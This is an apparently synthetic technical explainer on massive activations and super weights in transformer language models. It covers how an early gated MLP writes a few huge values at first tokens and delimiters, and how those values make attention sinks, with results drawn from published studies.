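# Massive activations and super weights in language models, and how they build the attention sink

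## The parts of a transformer involved, and what a massive activation is

A massive activation is a single number inside a language model that is thousands of times larger than the numbers around it. In LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, a typical value in the internal state has a magnitude of about 0.2, but one value at the first token is about 2,600. Sun, Chen and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They fed the model short sentences and found at most four such values among the roughly 40,000 in its state after a middle layer. The model stops working if these few values are set to zero. The tokens where they occur receive most of the model's attention, and their size makes it harder to store the model in fewer bits.

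### The residual stream

LLaMA-2-7B is a transformer, the design behind most large language models. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. An embedding table then gives each token a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the model passes these vectors through 32 layers. Every layer has two blocks, an attention block and then an MLP (a feed-forward network, which many papers abbreviate to FFN). A block does not replace a token's vector. It computes an update and adds it:

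h ← h + F(RMSNorm(h))

In this formula, h is the running vector of one token and F is the block. An attention block also uses the vectors of earlier tokens. The running vector is usually called the residual stream, and each of its 4,096 coordinates is called a dimension or, in some papers, a "channel" or "feature". After the last layer, a final normalisation and a final matrix turn each token's stream into a score for every vocabulary entry. These scores are the model's prediction of the next token.

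RMSNorm rescales a vector to a fixed length. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of layer normalisation, an older operation that also subtracts the mean. RMSNorm divides each value by the root mean square of all the values in the vector. For a vector with d entries, the root mean square equals the length ‖h‖ divided by √d, so the operation comes to

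RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

The model also multiplies each dimension by a learned gain, which the formula omits because the next matrix can absorb it. With d = 4,096, every normalised vector has length √d = 64, so no entry can exceed 64.

For example, suppose all 4,096 values in a token's vector are 0.2. Their root mean square is 0.2, so RMSNorm turns each of them into 1. Changing one value to 2,600 raises the root mean square to about 40.6. RMSNorm then turns the large value into about 64 and each of the others into about 0.005, so the next block receives a vector with one large value and the rest close to zero.

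RMSNorm rescales only the copy of the stream that enters a block and leaves the stream itself unchanged. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026; a different Sun) unrolls the update to show that, after any number of blocks, the stream equals the original embedding plus the sum of every block's output so far. Nothing in that sum shrinks an earlier term, so if an early block adds 2,600 in some dimension, the 2,600 stays there until a later block adds something close to −2,600. This arrangement is called pre-norm, and most large language models use it (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*). The alternative, post-norm, normalises the sum itself at the end of each layer, which keeps the stream from growing without limit.

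### The gated MLP

The MLP works on each token separately. In LLaMA models it has three weight matrices, and for a normalised input h its output is

W_down ( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) )

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. W_gate and W_up both map the input to a wider intermediate vector, typically three or four times as wide in modern models. Each coordinate of that intermediate vector is a hidden unit.

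Each hidden unit has one row in W_up and one in W_gate, and each row takes a weighted sum of the input. The W_gate sum then goes through SiLU, the function x·σ(x), where σ is the logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1. SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into almost zero, which is why W_gate is called a "gate". The hidden unit's value is the W_up sum multiplied by the SiLU output. W_down, the down-projection, maps the hidden units back to the residual stream. Each entry of W_down sets how strongly one hidden unit writes to one dimension of the stream, and a super weight is an entry whose removal breaks the model.

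Each hidden unit is the product of two factors. When the gate is open, both factors grow in proportion to the input, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the hidden unit's value. In the older MLP with two matrices, each hidden unit depends on one weighted sum, so its value only doubles.

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) introduced this form of MLP, called SwiGLU, and compared several gated variants at equal size and computation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. When filling in missing text, SwiGLU reached a log-perplexity of 1.636, against 1.677 for the ordinary MLP. Shazeer offered no explanation for why gating helped. Many open models have since adopted SwiGLU, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 (*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, 2026).

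### Attention and the attention sink

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer of LLaMA-2-7B has 32 attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies every token's normalised vector by three matrices of its own, and so gives each token a query, a key and a value, all vectors of 128 numbers. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token it may attend to, and divides by √128. (LLaMA models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that word order counts.) The resulting scores s go through the softmax function, which turns them into weights:

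weight of token j = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

The head then multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds up the products. A final matrix combines the outputs of all 32 heads, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

The attention weights are always positive and sum to 1, so a head has to assign all of its weight even when nothing in the text is relevant.

The other constraint is the causal mask. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1 in every head of every layer, and its residual stream depends on its own embedding and nothing else in the text. Every later token can attend to the first one.

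An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many heads, regardless of its meaning. The first token is usually a sink, and in some models a delimiter such as a full stop is also a sink.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) coined the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, after coming across the phenomenon while trying to run models on very long texts. They ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, keeping only the latest 1,024 in memory, and perplexity rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens along with the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, which showed that the model needed tokens in the opening positions but that their content hardly mattered.

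Gu and colleagues measure how common attention sinks are by the sink ratio, the share of heads that have a sink. They count a head as having one if the first token receives an average weight above 0.3 from all the tokens in a text. For LLaMA-2-7B on natural text, the sink ratio is 92.47%. They concede that there is no principled reason for using exactly 0.3. They chose it because it is strict and because the result then depends little on the length of the text, but they still fix the length for fair comparisons, for example at 64 tokens.

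A simpler measure, the sink score, is the average fraction of attention that goes to the first token, without a threshold. Qiu and colleagues, cited in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), found a score of 46.7% in a model with 15 billion parameters, and 83% in one of its layers.

### What counts as massive

Under the working definition from Sun, Chen and colleagues, a value in the residual stream is a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in the model's state at that layer. The definition applies to the stream after the layer has added its output and excludes intermediate values inside a block.

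They describe the definition as loose, and their example includes a borderline case. The five largest magnitudes they report for LLaMA-2-7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, against a median of 0.2. The first four easily meet the definition. The fifth is above 100 but only about 800 times the median, and they count at most four massive activations in this model. The exact cutoff matters little because the magnitudes fall so quickly. The tenth largest is 46, the hundredth is 10.6, and 99% of all values are no larger than about 1.1.

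Massive activations always occur in the same few dimensions of a given model, called its massive dimensions. In LLaMA-2-7B, these are dimensions 1415 and 2533. A token that carries massive activations is a spike token. Massive activations are easy to confuse with the "outlier features" that Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022. An outlier feature is a whole dimension whose values are moderately high, above 6, across many tokens and layers, whereas a massive activation is a single value at one token. Sun, Chen and colleagues found ten outlier features in LLaMA-2-7B, none of them in a massive dimension.

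### Layer numbers, and the path of one value

Papers number a model's layers in three ways, which makes it easy to confuse layers when comparing them. Sun, Chen and colleagues count whole layers from 1, and report that the massive activations of LLaMA-2-7B first appear in layer 2. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, call the same layer "layer 1" because they count from zero, to match the indices in the Hugging Face software library. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention blocks and MLPs separately, starting from 1, so the 32 layers become 64 blocks, with odd numbers for attention and even numbers for MLPs. An MLP's block number is therefore twice its layer number counted from 1, and the MLP of layer 2 is block 4.

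*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "block" to mean a whole layer and counts from zero, so its "block 1" is the second layer of a model.

| Paper | What it counts | First number | Name for layer 2, or for its MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | whole layers | 1 | layer 2 |
| Yu and colleagues | whole layers | 0 | layer 1 |
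| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | attention blocks and MLPs separately | 1 | block 4 |
| Mao and colleagues | whole layers, under the name "blocks" | 0 | block 1 |

"Layer 2", counting whole layers from 1, is the simplest of these names and the best one to use. Dimension numbers don't need converting between papers. Sun, Chen and colleagues identify 2533 as a massive dimension, and Yu and colleagues locate the model's super weight in row 2533 of the down-projection.

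In LLaMA-2-7B, the residual stream of the first token has values of ordinary size up to the attention block of layer 2. The MLP of layer 2, the step-up layer, then creates the massive activations by adding enormous values in the two massive dimensions. Later blocks typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those dimensions, so the values stay almost constant until layer 30. In these layers, RMSNorm turns the stream of any spike token into nearly the same vector, with a few large entries and the rest close to zero. The keys that attention heads compute from this vector are nearly constant too, and many heads give these tokens most of their weight. The MLP of layer 31, the step-down layer, adds values of about the same size and the opposite sign, which returns the stream to its ordinary range before the model makes its prediction.

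## Which dimensions, tokens and layers carry massive activations

To check whether LLaMA-2-7B's two massive dimensions were a quirk, Sun, Chen and colleagues examined 25 language models from eight families. For the systematic measurements, they took 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. Every model they describe has a handful of enormous values, which always appear in the same few dimensions of that model. The tokens that carry these values differ from one model to the next.

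| Model | Five largest magnitudes | Median | Massive dimensions | Spike tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token; first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 50.5; 47 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" |

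### Fixed dimensions and nearly fixed values

The number of massive activations is the number of massive dimensions times the number of spike tokens. LLaMA-2-7B has four massive activations when the text contains a full stop or a newline, and two otherwise. LLaMA-2-13B always has two. Its third-largest activation is only 51, so the count does not depend on the exact cutoff.

Larger models do not always have larger massive activations. The largest value in LLaMA-2-13B is about half the largest in LLaMA-2-7B, while LLaMA-2-70B has values above 15,000.

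Within one model, the values hardly depend on the text. Across the 100 sequences, the two largest values in LLaMA-2-7B were 2556.8 ± 141.0 and −1507.0 ± 83.0 (mean and standard deviation). In LLaMA-2-13B they were −1277.5 ± 14.6 and −787.8 ± 8.0. The standard deviation is about 5.5% of the mean in the 7B model and about 1% in the 13B model. By contrast, at a position of median magnitude in LLaMA-2-7B, the standard deviation (0.3) was larger than the mean (0.2).

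The two dimensions also keep the same proportion to each other. In LLaMA-2-7B, the larger mean is 1.7 times the smaller, ignoring signs. The ratio is again about 1.7 within each pair of massive magnitudes in the table, 2,622 with 1,547 and 802 with 477. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe this as a recurring property of massive activations, with the affected dimensions always spiking together in almost fixed ratios. In Llama 3 8B, a later Meta model, they found three such dimensions, 788, 1384 and 4062.

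Fine-tuning seldom changes which dimensions carry massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared LLaMA-2 and Mistral models with their instruction-tuned versions and found the values and positions of the massive activations largely unchanged, except in Mixtral-8x7B, where tuning removed them from the newline token. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B also share a massive dimension, 2070, which Sun, Chen and colleagues took as a hint that Mixtral's developers had started from Mistral's weights.

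### First tokens, delimiters and weak words

Sun, Chen and colleagues sort language models into three classes by their spike tokens:

- In LLaMA-2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token carries massive activations.
- In LLaMA-2-7B and its chat version, the first token carries them, and so does the first full stop or newline. Later full stops and newlines do not.
- In LLaMA-2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they occur at the first token, at delimiters including commas, and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of".

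The three sizes of LLaMA-2 fall into three different classes, so neither the model family nor the general recipe determines which tokens carry massive activations. Individual words are not reliable markers either. In LLaMA-2-70B, the token "2" carries massive activations in some contexts, such as dates and years, but not in others. In Mixtral, the tokens with massive activations are mostly near the beginning of a 4,096-token input.

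"First token" means whichever token comes first in the input. Many tokenizers can add a special start token before the text, but Sun, Chen and colleagues turned this option off for most of their experiments. When they turned it on, the massive activations in LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B stayed in the same locations, but some of Mixtral's moved to the start token.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the role of position more directly by putting each entry in a model's vocabulary at the start of the input. In LLaMA-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 entries became spike tokens. The share was at least 98.4% in all seven models they tried from the Llama family and Alibaba's open Qwen family. The exceptions were mostly rare characters from scripts with little training data. Entries that became spike tokens at the start rarely did so later in a text.

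*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines Qwen3-4B, whose input has no start token. The massive activations always appeared at the first token across inputs from several different tasks, so a fixed start embedding cannot be producing them.

### Early layers, with some exceptions

In many models, massive activations appear abruptly in one early layer. Sun, Chen and colleagues first see them after layer 2 in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, after layer 4 in LLaMA-2-13B and after layer 9 in LLaMA-2-70B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace them to the MLP of layer 7 in both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, once their block numbers are converted to whole layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the MLPs of layers 4 and 5 together produce them.

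In some models, the largest activations grow more gradually than in LLaMA-2-7B. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) plotted the largest value after each layer for 24 open models and saw two shapes. In Qwen2.5 and in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the curve jumps and then stays high. In Qwen3.5 and in Google's Gemma models, it climbs more smoothly and often peaks late. They sorted the curves by eye, without a numerical test, so a model between the two shapes could be placed in either group.

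### How massive activations differ from outlier features

In LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, none of the dimensions that carry massive activations is an outlier feature of the kind Dettmers and colleagues described. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this on 100 sequences. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeded 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, and they required this in more than 90 of the sequences. Ten dimensions met these criteria in LLaMA-2-7B and 25 in LLaMA-2-13B.

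Dimensions 1415 and 2533 of LLaMA-2-7B carry massive activations but are not outlier features. An outlier feature must be fairly large at at least 6% of tokens, which is about 246 in a sequence of 4,096. These dimensions are enormous at two tokens, which is too few however large the activations are, and they are not fairly large at hundreds of others.

The difference between outlier features and massive activations matters for any method that treats a dimension the same way at every token. An outlier feature needs more numerical range at a large share of tokens, while a massive dimension needs a very large range at one or two tokens and almost none elsewhere.

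### Sightings before 2024

Several groups had seen parts of the phenomenon earlier, as Sun, Chen and colleagues recount. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel found that some dimensions in GPT-2's second-to-last layer had values of up to 3,000. A few such dimensions dominated the standard measures of similarity between representations, making those measures misleading. In 2023, Heimersheim and Turner noticed that the length of the first token's vector in GPT-2 grows much faster from layer to layer than any other token's.

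Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) and Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied the same dimensions through the weights. They found unusually large gains in the normalisation layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-13B, and showed that setting these gains to zero severely degrades the model. In LLaMA-2-13B, the large gain is in dimension 2100, one of the two massive dimensions. These studies identified either the dimension or the token, and the 2024 survey showed that the values are large only in particular dimensions at particular tokens.

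### Newer open models

The broadest survey of models later than LLaMA-2 (2023) is by Chen and colleagues, who ran 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through 24 models from eight families. The texts included web pages, code, mathematics and Chinese. To check that a few odd texts had not produced the maxima, they repeated the measurement on random subsets for four of the models and got values of the same order of magnitude each time.

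They count 20 of the 24 models as having massive activations. Here is a selection, with the largest value in the layer they chose to represent each model:

| Model | Largest magnitude | Median at the same token | Ratio | Counted as massive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | about 570 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.0 | about 2,600 | yes |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.1 | about 5,600 | yes |
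| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 | about 2,800 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 | about 2,600 | yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.4 | about 280 | no |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | 1.5 | about 1,100 | yes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | about 22,000 | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 | about 7,200 | yes |

The count of 20 depends on a changed definition of massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare a value with the median of the whole state after a layer, across all tokens. Chen and colleagues compare it with the median of the same token's vector, which is a harder test if all the values at a spike token are somewhat enlarged. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails only for this reason. Chen and colleagues report that 90% of the values in that layer are no larger than about 1.4, so 7,968 is thousands of times the layer's median and would probably pass under the original definition.

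The other three models that fail are all Qwen3.5 models, and their largest values are small in absolute terms, at 122, 132 and 956. The fourth Qwen3.5 model, with 27 billion parameters, passes. A family of capable models can evidently have almost no massive activations.

The largest activation in Gemma 3 27B is more than 250 times the largest in LLaMA-2-7B. It is also far beyond 65,504, the largest number that the common 16-bit format float16 can hold, so Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, had to run the Gemma 3 models in 32 bits. A tenth of all values in the chosen layer of Gemma 3 27B are above about 317, so the fixed threshold of 100 does little to identify massive activations there. Only the comparison with the median still separates them from the other values. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B,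 an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

Within a family, larger models usually have larger maximum activations, although Gemma 2 9B has a lower maximum than Gemma 2 2B. The differences between families are far greater than size explains. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. Its largest activation is 23 times lower than that of Qwen3-32B, an ordinary model of similar total size. Chen and colleagues found a 14-fold gap in a second pair, from Qwen3.5. They rightly treat the two pairs as only suggestive, since the developers may have trained the paired models differently. Mixtral is also a mixture-of-experts model but has larger values than LLaMA-2-7B, so the design alone does not guarantee small ones.

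This survey leaves open which tokens and dimensions hold the maxima. The experiments with first tokens partly answer this for Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and their results agree with earlier findings. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, November 2026) seems at first to disagree. It reports massive activations at every token in Pythia, a set of open research models, and also in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. The paper acknowledges that LLaMA-2 does not behave this way.

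Most of the disagreement probably comes from the word "massive". Fahradyan and colleagues track the three largest values in each token's vector, without requiring them to be 1,000 times the median. Their plots would therefore include a dimension that is moderately large everywhere, which is an outlier feature in the older vocabulary. Qwen2.5 can easily have both such dimensions and a first token with far larger values. Their results do show that large values at a few coordinates are common well beyond language models. They found them in a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, which has no tokens or attention. In that network, the large coordinates change with the digit in the image, unlike dimensions 1415 and 2533, which are fixed.

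### Vision transformers and register tokens

A vision transformer treats patches of an image as tokens. It has no causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other, and no patch has the special position that the first token has in a language model. If massive activations depended entirely on that position, vision transformers should not have them.

Some vision transformers also have massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues examined 24-layer models trained with CLIP, which learns to match images with captions; DINOv2, which learns from images without labels; and MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. The CLIP and DINOv2 models each have fewer than four massive activations, in fixed dimensions. The patches that carry them vary from image to image, with no obvious pattern. They also appear later than in language models, after layer 13 in CLIP. The MAE model has no massive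 activations, but its dimension 927 is similarly large at all tokens, so it resembles an outlier feature.

The location of massive activations can depend on the model. In a small vision transformer that Fahradyan and colleagues trained, the largest values are at the class token, an extra token whose output the model uses to make its prediction.

In 2023, Darcet and colleagues reported that attention maps in vision transformers often contain a few odd patches that attract attention for no visible reason. They added a few learnable tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The attention maps became smooth and the models performed better. Their explanation was that the model had been using unimportant patches to collect information about the whole image, and that the registers gave it a better place to do so.

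Sun, Chen and colleagues offer a different reading. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, massive activations no longer occur in the patches but only in register 3, which also receives most of the class token's attention in the last layer. To test whether registers hold information about the image, the team replaced every register's vector, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, which removed any information about the particular image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, went from 81.9% to 81.7%, from 84.8% to 85.0% and from 86.3% to 86.2% in three model sizes, and stayed at 87.0% in the fourth.

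The registers therefore work just as well when held constant, at least for classifying images. Tasks that need finer detail, such as outlining objects, might still use image-specific content from the registers, which this experiment would not detect. The result suggests that massive activations will appear at a token with no content of its own if the model has one. In language models, the closest equivalents are first tokens and full stops.

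### A diffusion language model with one dominant dimension

LLaDA-8B departs furthest from the LLaMA-2 pattern. It is a diffusion language model, so it starts from a text with many masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right like an ordinary language model. Its architecture is nearly identical to Llama-3.1-8B's, which makes the two easy to compare.

Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, ran both models on 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, masking a random share of the tokens for LLaDA. In LLaDA, dimension 3848 is very large at every position through roughly the first half of the layers, up to five times as large as the next largest dimension. Masking made little difference to the result. The dimension is so dominant that the residual streams after different early layers point in almost the same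 direction, even when the layers are more than 15 apart. Leaving dimension 3848 out of the calculation removes much, but not all, of this similarity.

By the definitions above, dimension 3848 looks more like an extraordinarily large outlier feature than a set of massive activations, because it is large at all tokens. It is hard to tell from these measurements whether its individual values would count as massive, because Conzelmann and colleagues measured magnitudes at the input to the attention matrices, after RMSNorm had rescaled each vector.

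LLaDA depends heavily on this one dimension. Removing it lowered accuracy from 83% to 0% on a small sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the model repeated single words such as "buy". Removing the largest dimension of Llama-3.1-8B, number 291, lowered accuracy by only four percentage points.

The experiment shows only that Llama-3.1-8B can do without the dimension that is largest on average, not that it can do without a massive one. Conzelmann and colleagues chose the dimension to remove by its magnitude averaged over all positions. A huge value at one token in 2,048 barely raises that average, especially after RMSNorm has capped it. Dimension 291 is also not among the three massive dimensions that Sun, Canziani and colleagues found in the closely related Llama 3 8B.

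Conzelmann and colleagues attribute LLaDA's unusual layers to the diffusion objective. To support this, they trained two 160-million-parameter models that differed only in their objective. A second diffusion model, DREAM-7B, does not share the pattern. Its developers started from the finished weights of Qwen2.5-7B and trained it to fill in masked text, and the similarities between its layers still look almost exactly like Qwen's. Training on masked text is evidently not enough to create the dominant dimension in a model that has already learned to predict text from left to right.

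## How one early MLP writes the massive values

In LLaMA-2-7B, the MLP of layer 2 adds the massive activations in a single step. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same kind of jump at one or two early MLPs in every Llama and Qwen model they examined. There are two competing explanations of this step. In both, the MLP's output grows with the square of a quantity in its input. That quantity is the input's component along a direction spread over many coordinates in one explanation, and the value of a single coordinate in the other.

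### Where the large values first appear

*Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot et al., 2026) measured the jump in 25 vision-language models. These models attach an image encoder to an existing language model and keep the language model's massive dimensions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the same massive dimensions as LLaMA-2-7B, the largest value at the spike token rises from 1 before layer 2 to 1,320 after it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it rises from 20 to 13,440 in layer 7. In two models, built on GLM-4-9B and Gemma-2-2B, the massive values instead grow over many layers, and no layer adds more than 330. Both language models normalise the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, which probably limits how much one layer can add.

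The values are already large before the MLP's down-projection. Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, ran 512 texts from C4, a collection of web pages, through a range of models and recorded the largest number entering each weight matrix. In models with gated MLPs, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma, the extreme inputs were at the down-projections of a few early and late layers. These inputs are the hidden units, which are the products of gate and up values, so the extreme numbers arise in that multiplication and the down-projection passes them on to the residual stream.

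Yang and colleagues call these extreme hidden units "activation spikes". They occur in the layers where the residual stream jumps, and at a couple of tokens, such as the start token and the first newline, which are the same kinds of token that carry massive activations. Very few matrices are involved. The team ranked the matrices in Mistral-7B by how much their inputs varied between tokens. Rounding the inputs of the top four to 8 bits raised perplexity from 8.35 to 69.45, while rounding the inputs of four from the middle of the ranking left it at 8.35.

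Older models without gates also had large values in the residual stream, but the inputs to their down-projections were modest. Gating is therefore linked more closely to extreme hidden units than to massive activations in general. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) also reports spikes in a model whose MLPs have no gate.

*House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) identified the hidden units responsible for the massive values by following the start token through the first three layers of Llama-3-8B. The extreme values first appear among the hidden units of layer 2, the largest of which include units 2427 and 198. In LLaMA-2-7B, the largest hidden units of layer 2 include 7890 and 10411. The super weight connects unit 7890 to dimension 2533.

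The team then tested how much Llama-3-8B depends on these units. They zeroed the rows of W_gate and W_up for the five largest hidden units, which make up about 0.0005% of the model's parameters. Average perplexity on three text collections rose from 8.2 to 122.7, and average accuracy on five standard tasks fell from 73.0% to 39.4%. When they instead kept only those five pairs of rows and zeroed the rest of both matrices, perplexity was about 21 and accuracy was 71.0%, so the five units provide most of this MLP's benefit on these tests.

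In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether such units cause the massive values. They ranked LLaMA-2's hidden units by how much each one added to the first token's residual stream, then set the top-ranked units to zero. This sharply reduced the length of the first token's vector. They report similar results for LLaMA-1, LLaMA-3 and Mistral.

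### The MLP as a quadratic amplifier

Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the jump with the algebra of the gated MLP. Let h be the normalised vector that enters the MLP, and let g_i and u_i be the rows of W_gate and W_up for hidden unit i. The value of that unit is

SiLU(g_i·h) × (u_i·h)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, so the team simplified the formula by replacing SiLU(x) with x. To justify this, they ran 1,024 sentences from C4 through LLaMA-2-7B and compared the gate sums before and after SiLU. At spike tokens in the step-up and step-down MLPs, SiLU did not change the direction or length of the vector of gate sums much.

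Without SiLU, hidden unit i equals (g_i·h)(u_i·h). The down-projection multiplies each hidden unit by a weight D_ki and adds up the results, so the output in dimension k is

output_k ≈ Σ_i D_ki (g_i·h)(u_i·h) = hᵀ U_k h, with U_k = Σ_i D_ki g_i u_iᵀ

This is a quadratic form, because h appears twice in every term.

Replacing U_k with its symmetric part, S_k = ½(U_k + U_kᵀ), gives the same output. The advantage is that any symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular directions s_1, …, s_d, called eigenvectors, each with a number λ_m, called its eigenvalue, such that

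hᵀ S_k h = Σ_m λ_m (s_m·h)²

The output in dimension k is thus a weighted sum of squares, and each square measures how far h extends along one direction.

In an ordinary dimension of LLaMA-2-7B, no eigenvalue stands out. In a massive dimension, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so a single term is a good approximation:

output_k ≈ λ (s·h)²

The eigenvector s is the trigger direction. RMSNorm gives h a length of √d, so s·h equals √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between h and the trigger direction. Substituting this gives

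output_k ≈ λ d cos²θ

Sun, Canziani and colleagues print the last step as λ√d cos θ, accidentally dropping the squares that appear in the line before. Ngnawé and colleagues use the correct form.

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. A vector whose cosine with the trigger direction is 0.8 exceeds this typical value by a factor of about 50, and squaring raises the factor to about 2,600. The table gives the output for λ = 1 and d = 4,096.

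| Cosine between h and the trigger direction | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.016 | about 1 |
| 0.1 | 41 |
| 0.4 | 655 |
| 0.8 | 2,621 |
| 1 | 4,096 |

This formula explains several regularities in massive activations. They occur in few dimensions because few of the matrices U_k are large. In LLaMA-2-7B, the unusually large ones belong to the massive dimensions and appear only in the step-up and step-down MLPs. These matrices have nearly the same dominant eigenvector, so a vector that triggers one massive dimension triggers all of them.

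The formula also accounts for the fixed ratios between massive activations. If two dimensions have the same trigger direction, the factor d cos²θ is the same for both, and their outputs differ only through their eigenvalues. In LLaMA-2-7B, the two eigenvalues would then have opposite signs and differ in magnitude by a factor of about 1.7, as the massive activations do. A token less aligned with the trigger direction gets smaller values in both dimensions, in the same ratio. The smaller pair of massive activations in that model is about 31% as large as the larger pair, so by the formula its token's cosine must be about 55% as large.

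The weights of LLaMA-2-7B suggest why the massive dimensions have a common trigger direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, for massive dimensions, the down-projection has abnormally large entries at certain hidden units, and that the gate and up rows of those units are nearly parallel. If one such unit, i, dominates, S_k has only one large eigenvalue, D_ki‖g_i‖‖u_i‖, and its eigenvector points along the two parallel rows. This eigenvector is the same for every dimension that unit i writes to, and only the weight D_ki changes. The unit's column in the down-projection therefore determines which dimensions are massive and the ratios between them.

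A large eigenvalue produces massive activations only if a token's vector points in the right direction. Ngnawé and colleagues calculated from the weights alone how much each MLP could write to a massive dimension if its input pointed in the best possible direction. Of 722 MLPs in 18 language models, 237 could write more than 5,000. In Qwen3-4B, ten MLPs could. The layer 2 MLP in that model could write 8,850, but on real text it adds nothing to the massive dimension at the spike token. The layer 7 MLP could write 28,879, and it adds 11,072 at the spike token and about 5 at an ordinary token. No other layer adds more than a few hundred, and the last two subtract. Layer 7 adds so much because the earlier layers treat first tokens in a way that leaves the spike token well aligned with the trigger direction when it reaches layer 7.

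### A single gating channel

Mao and colleagues argue that one coordinate of the MLP's input controls the jump in activation size. They studied LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 2,048 dimensions, using five sequences of five randomly chosen tokens. The layer 2 MLP produces this model's massive activations. In one sequence, the first token's input to this MLP was 8.807 in coordinate 894 and below 2 in magnitude in every other coordinate. The other four tokens had values between −0.763 and 1.029 in coordinate 894, and the MLP produced no massive activations for them.

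They call coordinate 894 the model's massive activation gating channel. A gating channel is a coordinate of the MLP's input and generally differs from the massive dimensions, which are coordinates of its output. In LLaMA-2-7B, they identify coordinate 310 as the gating channel.

A theorem describes what happens to the output when one input coordinate becomes very large. Let x be the value in coordinate i, and hold the other coordinates fixed. As x grows, the output y of the MLP approaches

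y ≈ x² Σ_j α_j ω_j

Here ω_j is column j of the down-projection, rescaled to length 1. If the gate weight from coordinate i to hidden unit j is positive, the coefficient α_j is that weight times the corresponding up weight times the original length of column j. Otherwise α_j is zero.

In the proof, each gate sum is x times a gate weight plus a constant. As x grows, sums with positive weights grow without limit and SiLU passes them almost unchanged (the gate is open), while sums with negative weights fall without limit and SiLU turns them into almost zero. Each up sum also grows in proportion to x, so every hidden unit with an open gate grows as x². The down-projection then adds up the columns of these hidden units. When x is large and negative, the same argument applies, but the gates with negative weights are open.

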